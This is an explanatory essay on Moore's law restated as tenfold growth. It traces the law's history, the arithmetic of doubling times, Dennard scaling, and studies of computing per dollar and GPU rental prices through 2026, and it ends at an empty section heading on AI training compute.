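# Moore's law as tenfold growth, and what several more orders of magnitude of computing would mean

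## Moore's law restated as a tenfold gain every few years

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who published the first version in 1965 while running research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, and who co-founded Intel three years later. Forecasters who look several decades ahead often restate the trend as a tenfold gain in computing power every five to seven years, which compounds to a factor of a million or a billion over longer periods.

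Restating Moore's law as a tenfold gain every few years takes one line of arithmetic, but people use the restated law to make more ambitious claims than Moore had in mind. They usually argue that computing has grown at a steady rate, that it will keep growing, and that once there is enough of it, some particular thing, often a feat of artificial intelligence, will become possible. Even the first premise needs care, because "computing" covers several quantities that have grown at different rates, and because a small difference in growth rate compounds into an enormous difference in the total after thirty years.

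### Where the one year, the two years and the 18 months come from

Moore's original argument was about cost. In the mid-1960s the military was the main buyer of integrated circuits, which cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, published in the trade magazine *Electronics*, Moore (1965) predicted that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option. He reasoned that putting more components, such as transistors and resistors, on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. But a more complex circuit is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, and beyond some point the scrapped chips cost more than the extra components save. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip, which changes from year to year. Moore put that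 number at 50 for 1965 and about 1,000 for 1970, when he expected the manufacturing cost per component to be a tenth of what it was in 1965.

The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been roughly doubling every year. Moore thought this rate would hold for at least another ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes a line through five points. Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that the first was a single transistor from 1959 and the last was a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet released. From six years of data, he projected a further thousandfold rise. The figures in Moore's 1965 paper are also slightly inconsistent, since going from 50 components to 1,000 in five years is a factor of 20, while five doublings would give 32. Moore wanted to show that electronics would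 get cheap and did not expect the curve to be precise.

Moore had predicted ten doublings in the first ten years and later counted nine, at an anniversary event that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by 1980, because designers had removed nearly all the wasted space from their chips and could gain little more that way. His example was the charge-coupled device, a kind of memory chip with almost no wasted space. He expected a series of these memories to sustain the yearly doubling for a few more years, but they failed as products because stray radiation from the packaging erased stored bits, and the slowdown came at once. By his own later count, doubling took about 21 months from 1975 on, close to the two years he had forecast.

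The figure of 18 months came from Intel's marketing. Dave House, a former Intel manager who hosted the 2005 event, explained there that doubling transistors every two years was "a nice factor" but did little to sell microprocessors. Performance was doubling about every 18 months, and Intel promoted that number while competing with makers of RISC processors, which use simpler instructions. People then repeated the figure as if it applied to transistors. Some accounts date House's figure to 1975, which fits badly with his account because RISC chips reached the market only in the 1980s. In Gibbs's September 1997 interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore protested that he "never said 18 months". In Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, he conceded that the number of transistors had doubled that fast for a while.

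Moore's law is an observed long-term trend in technology, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) describes it, not a law of physics. Mollick (2006), in a history of the idea, argues that it is a succession of different laws, each suited to the industry of its day. The observation later became a target. American chipmakers wrote a common roadmap that set a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, and then individual firms tried to get ahead of it, which cut the interval to two. Mollick credits much of this to foreign competition in memory chips. Moore told Gibbs that once Japanese firms saw memory sizes going up in steps of four, they "could multiply by four as well as any of us".

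A firm that falls behind Moore's law makes slower, more expensive chips than its competitors, so they all spend money to keep up. Intel alone expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997. This spending helps to explain why the trend was so regular. The trend continues only as long as firms find it worth paying for, which is a reason not to treat its regularity as a fact about silicon.

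### From doublings to factors of ten

An order of magnitude (OOM for short) is a factor of ten, so that n orders of magnitude are a factor of 10^n. Three make a thousand and six make a million. The doubling time of a growing quantity is the time it takes to double, and its tenfold time is the time it takes to grow by a factor of ten. If a quantity starts at N₀ and has a doubling time of d years, then after t years it stands at

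N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

It has grown tenfold when 2^(t/d) equals 10. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

tenfold time = d × log₂(10) ≈ 3.32 × d.

A tenfold gain takes about 3.32 doublings, since three doublings make 8 and four make 16. If a source gives an annual growth rate g instead of a doubling time (0.41 for 41 percent), the quantity grows by a factor of 1 + g each year, or log₁₀(1 + g) orders of magnitude. The time to grow tenfold is then 1/log₁₀(1 + g) years.

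| Doubling time | Annual growth | OOM per year | Tenfold time | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 0.30 | 3.3 years | 9.0 OOM (about a billion) |
| 18 months | 59% | 0.20 | 5.0 years | 6.0 OOM (about a million) |
| 21 months | 49% | 0.17 | 5.8 years | 5.2 OOM (about 140,000) |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.15 | 6.6 years | 4.5 OOM (about 33,000) |
| 3 years | 26% | 0.10 | 10.0 years | 3.0 OOM (about 1,000) |

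Anyone who writes "tenfold every five years" is therefore using House's sales figure for performance. Moore's two-year doubling period gives a tenfold gain in a little over six and a half years.

As the last column shows, doubling times of 1.5, 2 and 3 years give gains of 6.0, 4.5 and 3.0 orders of magnitude over thirty years. All three could pass in conversation for "every couple of years or so", yet the fastest gives a thousand times the gain of the slowest. The doubling time affects the exponent, so increasing it from 1.5 to 3 years halves the number of orders of magnitude gained. Even the difference between Moore's official two years and the 21 months he later reported changes the thirty-year gain by more than a factor of four.

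Converting a growth rate to orders of magnitude can also help catch errors. In a speech, Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, compared the industry's yearly output of transistors with the number of ants on Earth. He said there was one transistor per ant that year and would be 1.8 the next, because, according to the transcript, output had grown about 18 percent a year for thirty years. But 18 percent is 0.07 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.2 over thirty years, and elsewhere in the speech Moore describes the market absorbing 10^8 times as many transistors over a few decades. A rate of 80 percent gives 7.7 orders of magnitude over thirty years and matches the increase from 1 to 1.8, so the 18 is almost certainly an error for 80.

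Mollick reports that memory chip density improved by 31 percent per year, "or a doubling around every 26 months", but growth of 31 percent compounded once a year doubles in about 31 months. The two numbers roughly match if the 31 percent is a continuous rate, the r in e^(rt), which is probably what his curve fit produced. Over thirty years, the total growth under the two readings differs by half an order of magnitude.

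Growth like this is hard to draw on ordinary graph paper because the values for the last few years are so much larger than the earlier ones. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Growth by a constant factor each year then makes a straight line, whose slope is the number of orders of magnitude per year. Moore's 1965 chart was a semi-log plot, with years along the bottom and a logarithmic scale up the side, although he marked the scale in powers of two rather than ten.

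Orders of magnitude are convenient mainly because they add. When several causes multiply together, their logarithms sum, so each one's share of the growth can be compared. Moore's 1975 paper is a good early example. In it, he split the roughly 65,000-fold rise in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines and spacings for about 32. Together these make 640, which left a factor of about 100 for what he called device and circuit cleverness, meaning layouts that wasted less silicon. In orders of magnitude, the sum is 1.3 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 4.8.

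Cleverness, the part about to run out, made up 2.0 of the 4.8, or a bit over two fifths. Moore later wrote that he rounded this to a half for simplicity. Halving the slope doubled the doubling time from one year to two. Without the rounding, the remaining 2.8 parts in 4.8 give a doubling time of about 20 and a half months, close to the 21 months he reported thirty years afterwards. Some of that agreement is presumably luck, given how approximate the inputs were.

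Dividing quantities likewise means subtracting their orders of magnitude. In the 1997 speech, Moore put the industry's revenue growth at about 20 percent a year over thirty years, which comes to 2.4 orders of magnitude. The number of transistors sold had risen by about 8 orders of magnitude, so the average price of a transistor must have fallen by about 5.6. Moore put the fall at "almost six orders of magnitude".

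### Seven quantities with one name

By the 1990s, people were using the term "Moore's law" for more than its original subject. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law*, observed that it had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, traces how its use spread from the cost of making chips to processor performance, the economics of computing and even social development, often well beyond what Moore's assumptions could support.

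The natural unit for questions about what computers can do is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that need not be whole. FLOP/s is how many of these a machine performs per second. The two are easy to confuse because some writers, including Our World in Data, use "FLOPS" for the rate. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, or about 10^4.9 seconds, completes about 10^19.9 FLOP. A transistor count doesn't determine either number. People use the name "Moore's law" for at least seven different quantities.

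| Quantity | Typical unit | What moves it besides smaller transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | a count | the area of the chip |
| Transistor density | transistors per square millimetre | tighter layouts, upright or stacked structures |
| Cost per transistor | dollars | the cost of processing silicon, the share of chips that work |
| Speed | FLOP/s, or clock cycles per second | chip design, the number of processors working at once |
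| Energy per operation | joules per FLOP | the operating voltage, specialised circuits |
| Computing per dollar | FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar | sellers' margins, how well the chip suits the work |
| Total computing in use | FLOP/s, summed over all machines | how many chips people buy and keep running |

The table does not include the exact quantity Moore plotted in 1965, which was the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest. Most later versions of the law dropped the requirement that the cost per component be at its minimum.

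The quantities in these rows can grow at different rates even when the industry is doing well. Until the mid-1990s, transistor density doubled only about every three years, but the number of transistors per chip doubled about every two because chips were also getting bigger. Speed can also rise with no change in the transistor count. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran at 20 million instructions per second in 1989 and at 41 million in a 1991 version with the same number of transistors.

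Total quantities grow at a different rate again, because they also depend on demand. Moore recalled in the 1997 speech that, for part of the 1970s, the number of transistors the industry shipped grew tenfold about every three years. That is slightly faster than doubling every year, at a time when he expected growth in the number per chip to slow to half that pace. The rest came from selling more chips, so treating the tenfold figure as a rate of technical progress confuses progress with the size of the market. The same mistake is easy to make with computing per dollar, whose growth has been measured separately.

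### Why the quantities once moved together

For a time, the choice among these rows hardly mattered, because all of them were improving at once. Moore called it a violation of Murphy's law: "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." The engineering behind this is Dennard scaling, a set of rules that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The main rule is to reduce a transistor's operating voltage in the same proportion as its dimensions.

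If a new generation of chips shrinks every length to 0.7 of its previous value, the area of a transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, so twice as many fit on the same silicon. The transistor's voltage and its capacitance, the charge it must take on per volt, also fall to 0.7. It switches in 0.7 of the time, which allows a clock about 1.4 times faster. The energy of each switching event is proportional to the capacitance times the voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 0.34. Power is that energy times the number of switches per second, so it falls to 0.34 × 1.4, or about half. Because each transistor's power and area both halve, a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.

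That last result made the recipe so useful because designers got twice the transistors and 1.4 times the speed with no new cooling problem. As long as a slice of silicon cost about the same to process, each transistor also cost half as much. A design that could use all the extra transistors did 2.8 times as much computing for the same power. With a new generation every two years, performance would then double about every 16 months. House's figure of 18 months is roughly what one would expect if designers captured most of that gain.

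The recipe depends on the voltage continuing to fall, but the voltage more or less stopped falling in the early 2000s. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. Running it at a lower voltage requires making it easier to turn on, which increases the leakage exponentially. Voltages had fallen from a standard 5 volts before 1990 to about 1 volt, and further cuts would have wasted too much power. A redesigned transistor allowed one more small reduction in 2012.

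If the voltage stays fixed instead, the energy per switch falls only to 0.7 of its previous value. With a clock 1.4 times faster, each transistor uses as much power as the larger one did, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Moore told the 2005 audience about an Intel colleague who plotted this trend. The curve had already passed the power density of a nuclear reactor and was a few years from that of the sun's surface.

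In response, manufacturers stopped raising the clock rate. It had risen from about 5 million cycles per second in IBM's 1981 personal computer to about 2 billion in 2000, and it levelled off at around 3.5 billion soon afterwards. This only partly solved the problem, because with voltage and clock rate both fixed, the heat per square millimetre still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation. So designers began to switch off or slow down parts of a chip while other parts were working.

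Transistor density kept nearly doubling every two years through the 2010s. Chipmakers could no longer use the extra transistors to make a single processor run much hotter and faster, so they put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Two cores do twice the work of one only if the work can be split evenly between them. If a tenth of a program's steps must run one after another, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however many cores it uses, but a job that applies the same operation to a large amount of data can keep getting faster as cores are added.

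Between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose by about 15 percent per generation, and after that by 30 percent or more. If density doubles and the cost per area rises by 30 percent, the cost per transistor falls to about 0.65 of its former level instead of 0.5. That is a drop of 0.19 orders of magnitude per generation, down from 0.30.

From about 2005, "Moore's law continues" could be true of transistor counts and false of clock speed in the same year. The history gives only weak support for treating the earlier period, when the two improved together, as normal and the later divergence as a breakdown. Chipmakers followed Dennard's rules at all closely for only about a decade, from the early 1990s to the early 2000s. Before then, voltages had mostly stayed at 5 volts while dimensions shrank. How much further density can improve and how much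 further energy use can improve are separate questions, and both depend on physics and money.

### What a chart in factors of ten makes hard to see

Restating Moore's law as tenfold growth works well for long spans. A factor of two doesn't matter when comparing the computers of 1960 with those of 2020, so it is useful that the scale makes it look tiny. But the scale also makes events that mattered a great deal at the time look tiny.

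On a chart that spans fifteen orders of magnitude and is fifteen centimetres tall, each factor of ten takes up one centimetre. If progress with a two-year doubling time halts completely for four years, the line ends up six millimetres lower than it would have been, and every later computer is a quarter as powerful as the old trend implied. A milder slowdown, from a two-year to a three-year doubling time lasting six years, lowers the line by three millimetres. Few readers would notice the change with real data scattered around the line.

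In his 1997 speech, Moore pointed to a peak in industry revenue in 1984 and the dip that followed. The dip hardly showed on semi-log paper, but Intel lost a third of its workforce because of it. Moore also agreed when Gibbs suggested that the smooth line hides many difficult engineering struggles. The doubling time for density fell from about three years to about a year and a half in the mid-1990s, then rose to about two years, but the record over half a century still looks like one straight line unless the slope is measured.

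The line is also straight partly because of which points were chosen. Mollick noticed that Moore's 1975 chart shows no chips between 1965 and 1968. Moore explained in a later paper that it had been hard to find products from those years that came close to what manufacturing could do. Omitting them was reasonable for his purpose, which was to trace the frontier of production. But his Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in *Science* in 1977 as a plain record of circuit complexity over time, and other writers copied Noyce's version. Mollick notes that the missing chips would fall below the line.

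A slowdown that has only just begun is hard for forecasters to judge. If the doubling time changes permanently from two years to three, growth after six years is 0.3 orders of magnitude short of the old trend, which looks the same on the chart as a temporary dip. After thirty years the shortfall is 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about thirty.

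## How fast computing per dollar has grown

The most useful version of Moore's law for planning a large computation describes price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Since the 1940s, price-performance has grown tenfold every five to eight years on average, depending on the measure of speed. Over shorter periods, tenfold growth has taken from under four years to more than ten.

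### The record since 1940

*Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the main long-run studies. The economist William Nordhaus published the earliest of them in 2001. He measured speed in standard operations per second, each a weighted mixture of additions and multiplications. By that measure, a dollar bought 55 percent more computing each year from 1940 on, or ten times more in a little over five years.

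Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the growth of computing speed per dollar for their 2008 study of whether computers could one day emulate a human brain. Measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), it grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 5.9. Measured in FLOP/s on the LINPACK benchmark, it grew tenfold every 7.7 years, with an interval of 6.5 to 9.2. In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended an older MIPS series and found growth of 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years, or tenfold every 5.2 years.

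The gap between MIPS and FLOP/s is larger than it looks. Over 74 years, the FLOP/s tenfold time of 7.7 years gives 9.6 orders of magnitude rather than 14.2, a difference of a factor of about 40,000. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a machine's FLOP/s rises as its MIPS to the power 0.89. This would lengthen the MIPS tenfold time only from 5.6 years to 6.3, so the rest of the gap is presumably due to differences in which machines have each kind of measurement. Since researchers count the computing used by AI in FLOP, the slower figure is more relevant to questions about AI.

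The agreement on five years is also weaker evidence than it seems. Nordhaus took much of his data from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series by Koh and Magee, which also came largely from Moravec. An error in Moravec's data on early machines would therefore affect both results in the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection by John McCallum, so their 5.6 years is a better check, though AI Impacts suspected that even these datasets share some sources.

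AI Impacts also noticed that the vertical scale on Nordhaus's chart appears to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. If every value is off by the same factor, the slope and the 55 percent figure don't change, but any absolute price read off the chart would be wrong by a factor of about ten million.

### The slow 2010s

Data this rough can still give a good long-run average. Grace (2017) pointed out that a data point can be wrong by three orders of magnitude without much affecting a trend that covers ten or fifteen, but an error that large hides what happened in the past few years. She and her colleagues at AI Impacts wanted to know whether the trend had continued, so they collected more precise prices and speeds for recent chips.

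AI Impacts (2017) studied graphics processing units, or GPUs, which had become the cheapest way to buy arithmetic. Companies first designed these chips to draw images, and they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. The study found that the most computing per dollar available each year had grown by somewhere between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 10 to 16 years, compared with an average of about four years over the previous quarter century.

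Those speeds came from manufacturers' specifications. As a check, AI Impacts used archived pages from Passmark, a company that runs its own speed tests and ranks chips by measured performance per dollar. The Passmark scores gave a tenfold time of 12 years. The group said it had looked for mistakes mainly when a result seemed unbelievable, so mistakes that gave believable results were more likely to remain.

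In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and computing, repeated the exercise with 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Across all of them, price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew tenfold every 8.2 years, with a 95 percent interval of 7.5 to 9.0. AI Impacts had found slower growth, but it had roughly tracked only the chips with the best price-performance. When Epoch AI kept only the best chip in each month, the tenfold time rose to 9.8 years, close to the bottom of the AI Impacts range. Both studies support a slowdown from the 1990s, though probably a milder one than "four years to twelve" suggests.

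Computing per dollar grew faster for the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, increasing tenfold every 6.9 years. Epoch AI warned that the faster growth might partly reflect laboratories spending more on top chips over the years, rather than faster improvement in the chips themselves.

The most optimistic figure in circulation was Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who spoke of GPUs improving 25-fold every five years, or tenfold every 3.6 years. The law covers speed and not price, but even the speed of the GPUs in Epoch AI's dataset grew more slowly, doubling every 2.31 years, or increasing 4.5-fold in five years. Epoch AI judged Huang's law "strongly overstated".

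### What counts as one operation

Earlier estimates of how long GPU computing per dollar takes to grow tenfold differed by up to a factor of three. The Median Group estimated 5 years in 2018. A year later, Asya Bergal got 14.7, 10.0 and 6.1 years from a single analysis, depending on the number format.

Computers use a fixed number of bits to store each value. Scientific work traditionally uses 64 or 32 bits, but AI programs can work with much less precision, and chip designers have added circuits that use 16, 8 or fewer. Bergal's 14.7 years is for 32-bit arithmetic and the 10.0 years is for 16-bit. The 6.1 years is for 16-bit arithmetic on circuits that multiply and add in one step, and it rests on nine data points, which Epoch AI thought too few. AI Impacts found that 64-bit price-performance made no progress for five years and then got worse. It attributed this to manufacturers reducing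 64-bit speed to increase the kind of speed their customers wanted.

A chip's peak speed depends heavily on the number format and the circuits used. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) listed peak speeds for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that cost about $1,600. Its general-purpose circuits do about 83 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Its matrix circuits, which only multiply grids of numbers, do 330 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 661 trillion on 8-bit ones. They reach 1,321 trillion if half the numbers in the grid are zeros that the chip can skip. The highest speed is 16 times the lowest, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude. At the pace found in Epoch AI's 2022 study, computing per dollar would take nearly ten years to grow that much.

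One remedy is to count bit-operations, the number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The RTX 4090 can do 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 661 trillion 8-bit ones, and both come to about 5,300 trillion bit-operations per second. Doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore doesn't raise a chip's count. This makes comparisons between generations fairer, but it leaves out a real gain for users whose programs work just as well with 8 bits as with 16, because switching doubles the work done per dollar.

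### A gain of 49 percent a year since 2023

In 2026 Epoch AI made a new estimate, measured in bit-operations, that covers 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the total speed of all the chips sold by the total amount spent on them, in 2025 dollars. A chip that few people buy therefore hardly affects the result, however good its value. The average rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar to about 1.4 × 10^12. The best-fitting trend is growth of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, tenfold growth takes 5.8 years, with a range of 4.5 to 7.5.

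The growth was uneven. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for individual chips into quarterly totals. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. In the last column, an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | none | 0.92 |
| Q4 2023 | 15.5 | none | 0.89 |
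| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | none | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, average price-performance grew only about 6 percent a year. Buyers had nothing much better than the H100, and its price fell slowly, from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. No chip got worse during 2023, but the average dipped because the H100's share of spending rose from about half to 86 percent, displacing chips that offered more speed per dollar. Then Blackwell arrived, and average price-performance roughly doubled in a year.

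The 49 percent growth rate averages one plateau and one jump, and it depends a good deal on how one fits the trend. Comparing the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year, or a tenfold gain in 6.8 years. A fit to the data available in mid-2024 would have predicted a tenfold gain in about forty years. Epoch AI's interval is probably too narrow as a guide to the next decade, because it comes from resampling twelve quarters that contain only one change of hardware generation.

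A longer comparison somewhat supports the central figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch. It therefore provides about 37 times as much computing per dollar after nine years, or a tenfold gain every 5.7 years. This is only one pair of chips from one manufacturer, but it spans several generations.

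The newer study's 5.8 years and the 2022 study's 8.2 years are not directly comparable, so the difference doesn't show that progress has sped up. The 2022 study covered GPUs of every kind, including those for games, in 32-bit arithmetic. The newer one covers AI chips at whatever they do fastest. Because it weights chips by spending, it also counts a shift by buyers towards better-value chips as growth, an effect Epoch AI warned about in 2022.

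### Peak speeds and profit margins

All of Epoch AI's speeds are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if its circuits never wait for data. Real programs run slower, by an amount that depends on the software, the memory and the connections between chips. If programs always reached the same fraction of peak speed, the growth rate would be unaffected. AI Impacts assumed roughly this in 2017, and the 12 years it measured for tenfold growth in Passmark scores per dollar fell within the 10 to 16 years it had found for peak speeds. The assumption is less reliable for today's AI systems because they spread one job over thousands of chips. If memory and networks improve more slowly than arithmetic, actual computing per dollar will grow more slowly than the peak figures.

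Prices cause a different problem because they include the seller's profit. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI used the prices that outside customers pay. Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI used the cost of having those chips made. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the scale in the table and Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3, but part of that gap comes from comparing Google's manufacturing cost with Nvidia's selling price.

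Margins can also change, as Nvidia's did. According to figures that another commenter on the LessWrong post took from company accounts, Nvidia made a profit of about $4 billion on revenue of $27 billion in 2022, and an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2023 the H100 offered only about 27 percent more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100. Some of the benefit of the H100's technical improvement probably went to Nvidia's shareholders rather than its customers.

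The reverse could also happen. In that second year Nvidia's revenue was about 3.6 times its direct costs. If competition had pushed its prices down to those costs, computing per dollar would have risen by 0.55 orders of magnitude, equal to about three years of growth at 49 percent a year. That could happen only once, and it would have left the company no money to develop the next chip.

### Buying a chip and renting one

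Many AI companies rent their computing by the hour, and a dollar of rent has recently bought less computing, even as purchase price-performance has improved. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), an article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the rental market and also helps arrange deals in it. The amount of computing a dollar rents on that chip therefore fell by 28 percent in five months. Growth of 49 percent a year would take about ten months to reverse that fall.

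Before this, the rent had been falling, as expected for an ageing chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. The midpoint is $3.05, so by October 2025 a dollar rented about 1.8 times as much H100 time as two and a half years earlier. Most of that gain had gone by April 2026, when the range was $2.10 to $2.70.

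Rent can move differently from purchase price because it also covers the server, the electricity and the building, and it rises when customers want more chips than anyone can install. A year of H100 time cost about $14,900 at the October rate and $20,600 at the March rate, while the chip sold for around $26,000 in 2025. Rents rose because demand for AI agents and for image and video generation took up nearly all the spare capacity, although most observers had expected them to drop as the better-value Blackwell chips came in.

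Memory made the shortage worse. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server manufacturers, worried about their margins, raised prices by more than the increase in their memory costs. Some operators then postponed or dropped plans for new clusters because the returns no longer looked high enough. According to SemiAnalysis, expensive memory thus held back supply just as demand rose sharply. Because both happened in the same months, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in rents each caused. Epoch AI's series misses most of this because it stops at the end of 2025 and covers only the price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server.

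Rents kept rising into the autumn. In September, 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, up from $2.69 the month before, and that a Blackwell B200 cost $6.75. These aren't one-year contract prices, so they don't extend the earlier series, but the H100 price also rose. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 from October 1, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. It also raised the hourly charge for memory on its non-GPU servers by about 41 percent, roughly twice the largest increase for any of its GPUs.

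The latest rental figures are mixed. According to the data firm Silicon Data, cited in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the spot rent of a B200 was 28 percent higher in November than in May. Rents had risen 22 percent on 12-month contracts and 14 percent on 24-month contracts, which suggests that the market expected the shortage to ease. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. These reports need not conflict, because rents could have peaked after May and started falling while still well above their May level. Rents change too much over a few months to be a good guide to the pace of technical progress, though they determine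 how much computing a company can afford this year.

### Is the growth rate itself rising?

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long claimed that the doubling time keeps shrinking, which goes further than any of these studies. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a chart of computing per dollar over the twentieth century that curves upward even on a logarithmic scale.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends the claim that growth is super-exponential. The post adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds that it falls close to the curve, which implies a doubling time of 0.93 years by that date. On this view, estimates of two to three years are too slow because they cover a single technology. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Measuring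 GPUs late in their S-curve would therefore show slow growth and miss the successor that restores the trend. The post predicts that computing per dollar will improve about a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030, compared with about tenfold under steady exponential growth.

The S-curves are plausible, but they don't imply acceleration. The long-run growth rate is the number of orders of magnitude each technology adds before the next takes over, divided by the years between takeovers. If both stay about the same, the result is exponential growth with some fluctuation. The growth rate rises only if successors arrive sooner or bring bigger gains each time, which has to be checked against the historical record.

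| Period | Tenfold time | Measure and study |
|---|---|---|
| 48 years up to about 1940 | about 20 years | MIPS, Muehlhauser and Rieber |
| 1960s and 1970s | more than 8.8 years | standard operations, Nordhaus |
| 1980 to 2001 | about 3.9 years | standard operations, Nordhaus |
| 2000 to 2014 | about 4 years | MIPS, Muehlhauser and Rieber |
| 2006 to 2021 | 8.2 years | 32-bit FLOP/s on GPUs, Epoch AI |
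| 2011 to 2017 | 10 to 16 years | 32-bit FLOP/s on the best-value GPUs, AI Impacts |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.8 years | bit-operations on AI chips, Epoch AI |

Growth sped up enormously around 1940, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones, so a curve that starts in 1900 has to bend upward. Nordhaus found that price-performance had been getting slightly worse before 1940. Since 1940, the growth rate has gone down, up, down and perhaps up again. The measures differ from row to row, so the exact ups and downs are not very reliable, but there is no sign that the doubling time is steadily shrinking. The pattern fits a series of unevenly spaced S-curves.

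The post argues that ten-year forecasts based on an exponential trend would always have been too low over the past century. But a forecaster in 2001 who extrapolated Nordhaus's rate for the previous two decades would have guessed too high. The post's formula comes from fitting Kurzweil's curve by eye, and one commenter asked how it would have performed on past data but got no answer. Another commenter, a former chip designer, noted that successive hundredfold gains since 1997 had taken 6, 9 and 11 years, which is a slowdown. His figures come from a Wikipedia list that AI Impacts had earlier called dubious, so they are weak evidence either way.

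The author's best reply was that price-performance depends on economics as well as physics, so mass production and lower margins could make chips cheaper even if they stopped getting faster. That is true, but lower margins could reduce prices by about half an order of magnitude, and the post's forecast requires an improvement of three orders of magnitude.

The years since the post appeared are a fairer test. Even if the doubling time had stayed at 0.93 years rather than shrinking further, computing per dollar would have grown nearly eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last of 2025. Epoch AI's average rose by a factor of 2.5. Comparing an H100 from 2023 with Google's TPU v6e gives a factor close to eight, but only if one uses Nvidia's selling price and Google's manufacturing cost. To reach a thousandfold by 2030 from the average at the end of 2025, computing per dollar would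 have to grow tenfold in less than two years, about twice as fast as in any period in the table.

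## Why AI's use of computing has grown faster than chips have improved

Buyers of AI chips have been getting about 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, but the computing used to train the largest AI models has grown much faster. Training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) it takes to train one model, has grown fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026. Fivefold growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, about four times the 0.17 that better price-performance adds, and developers made up the difference by spending more.

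### What the extra spending bought

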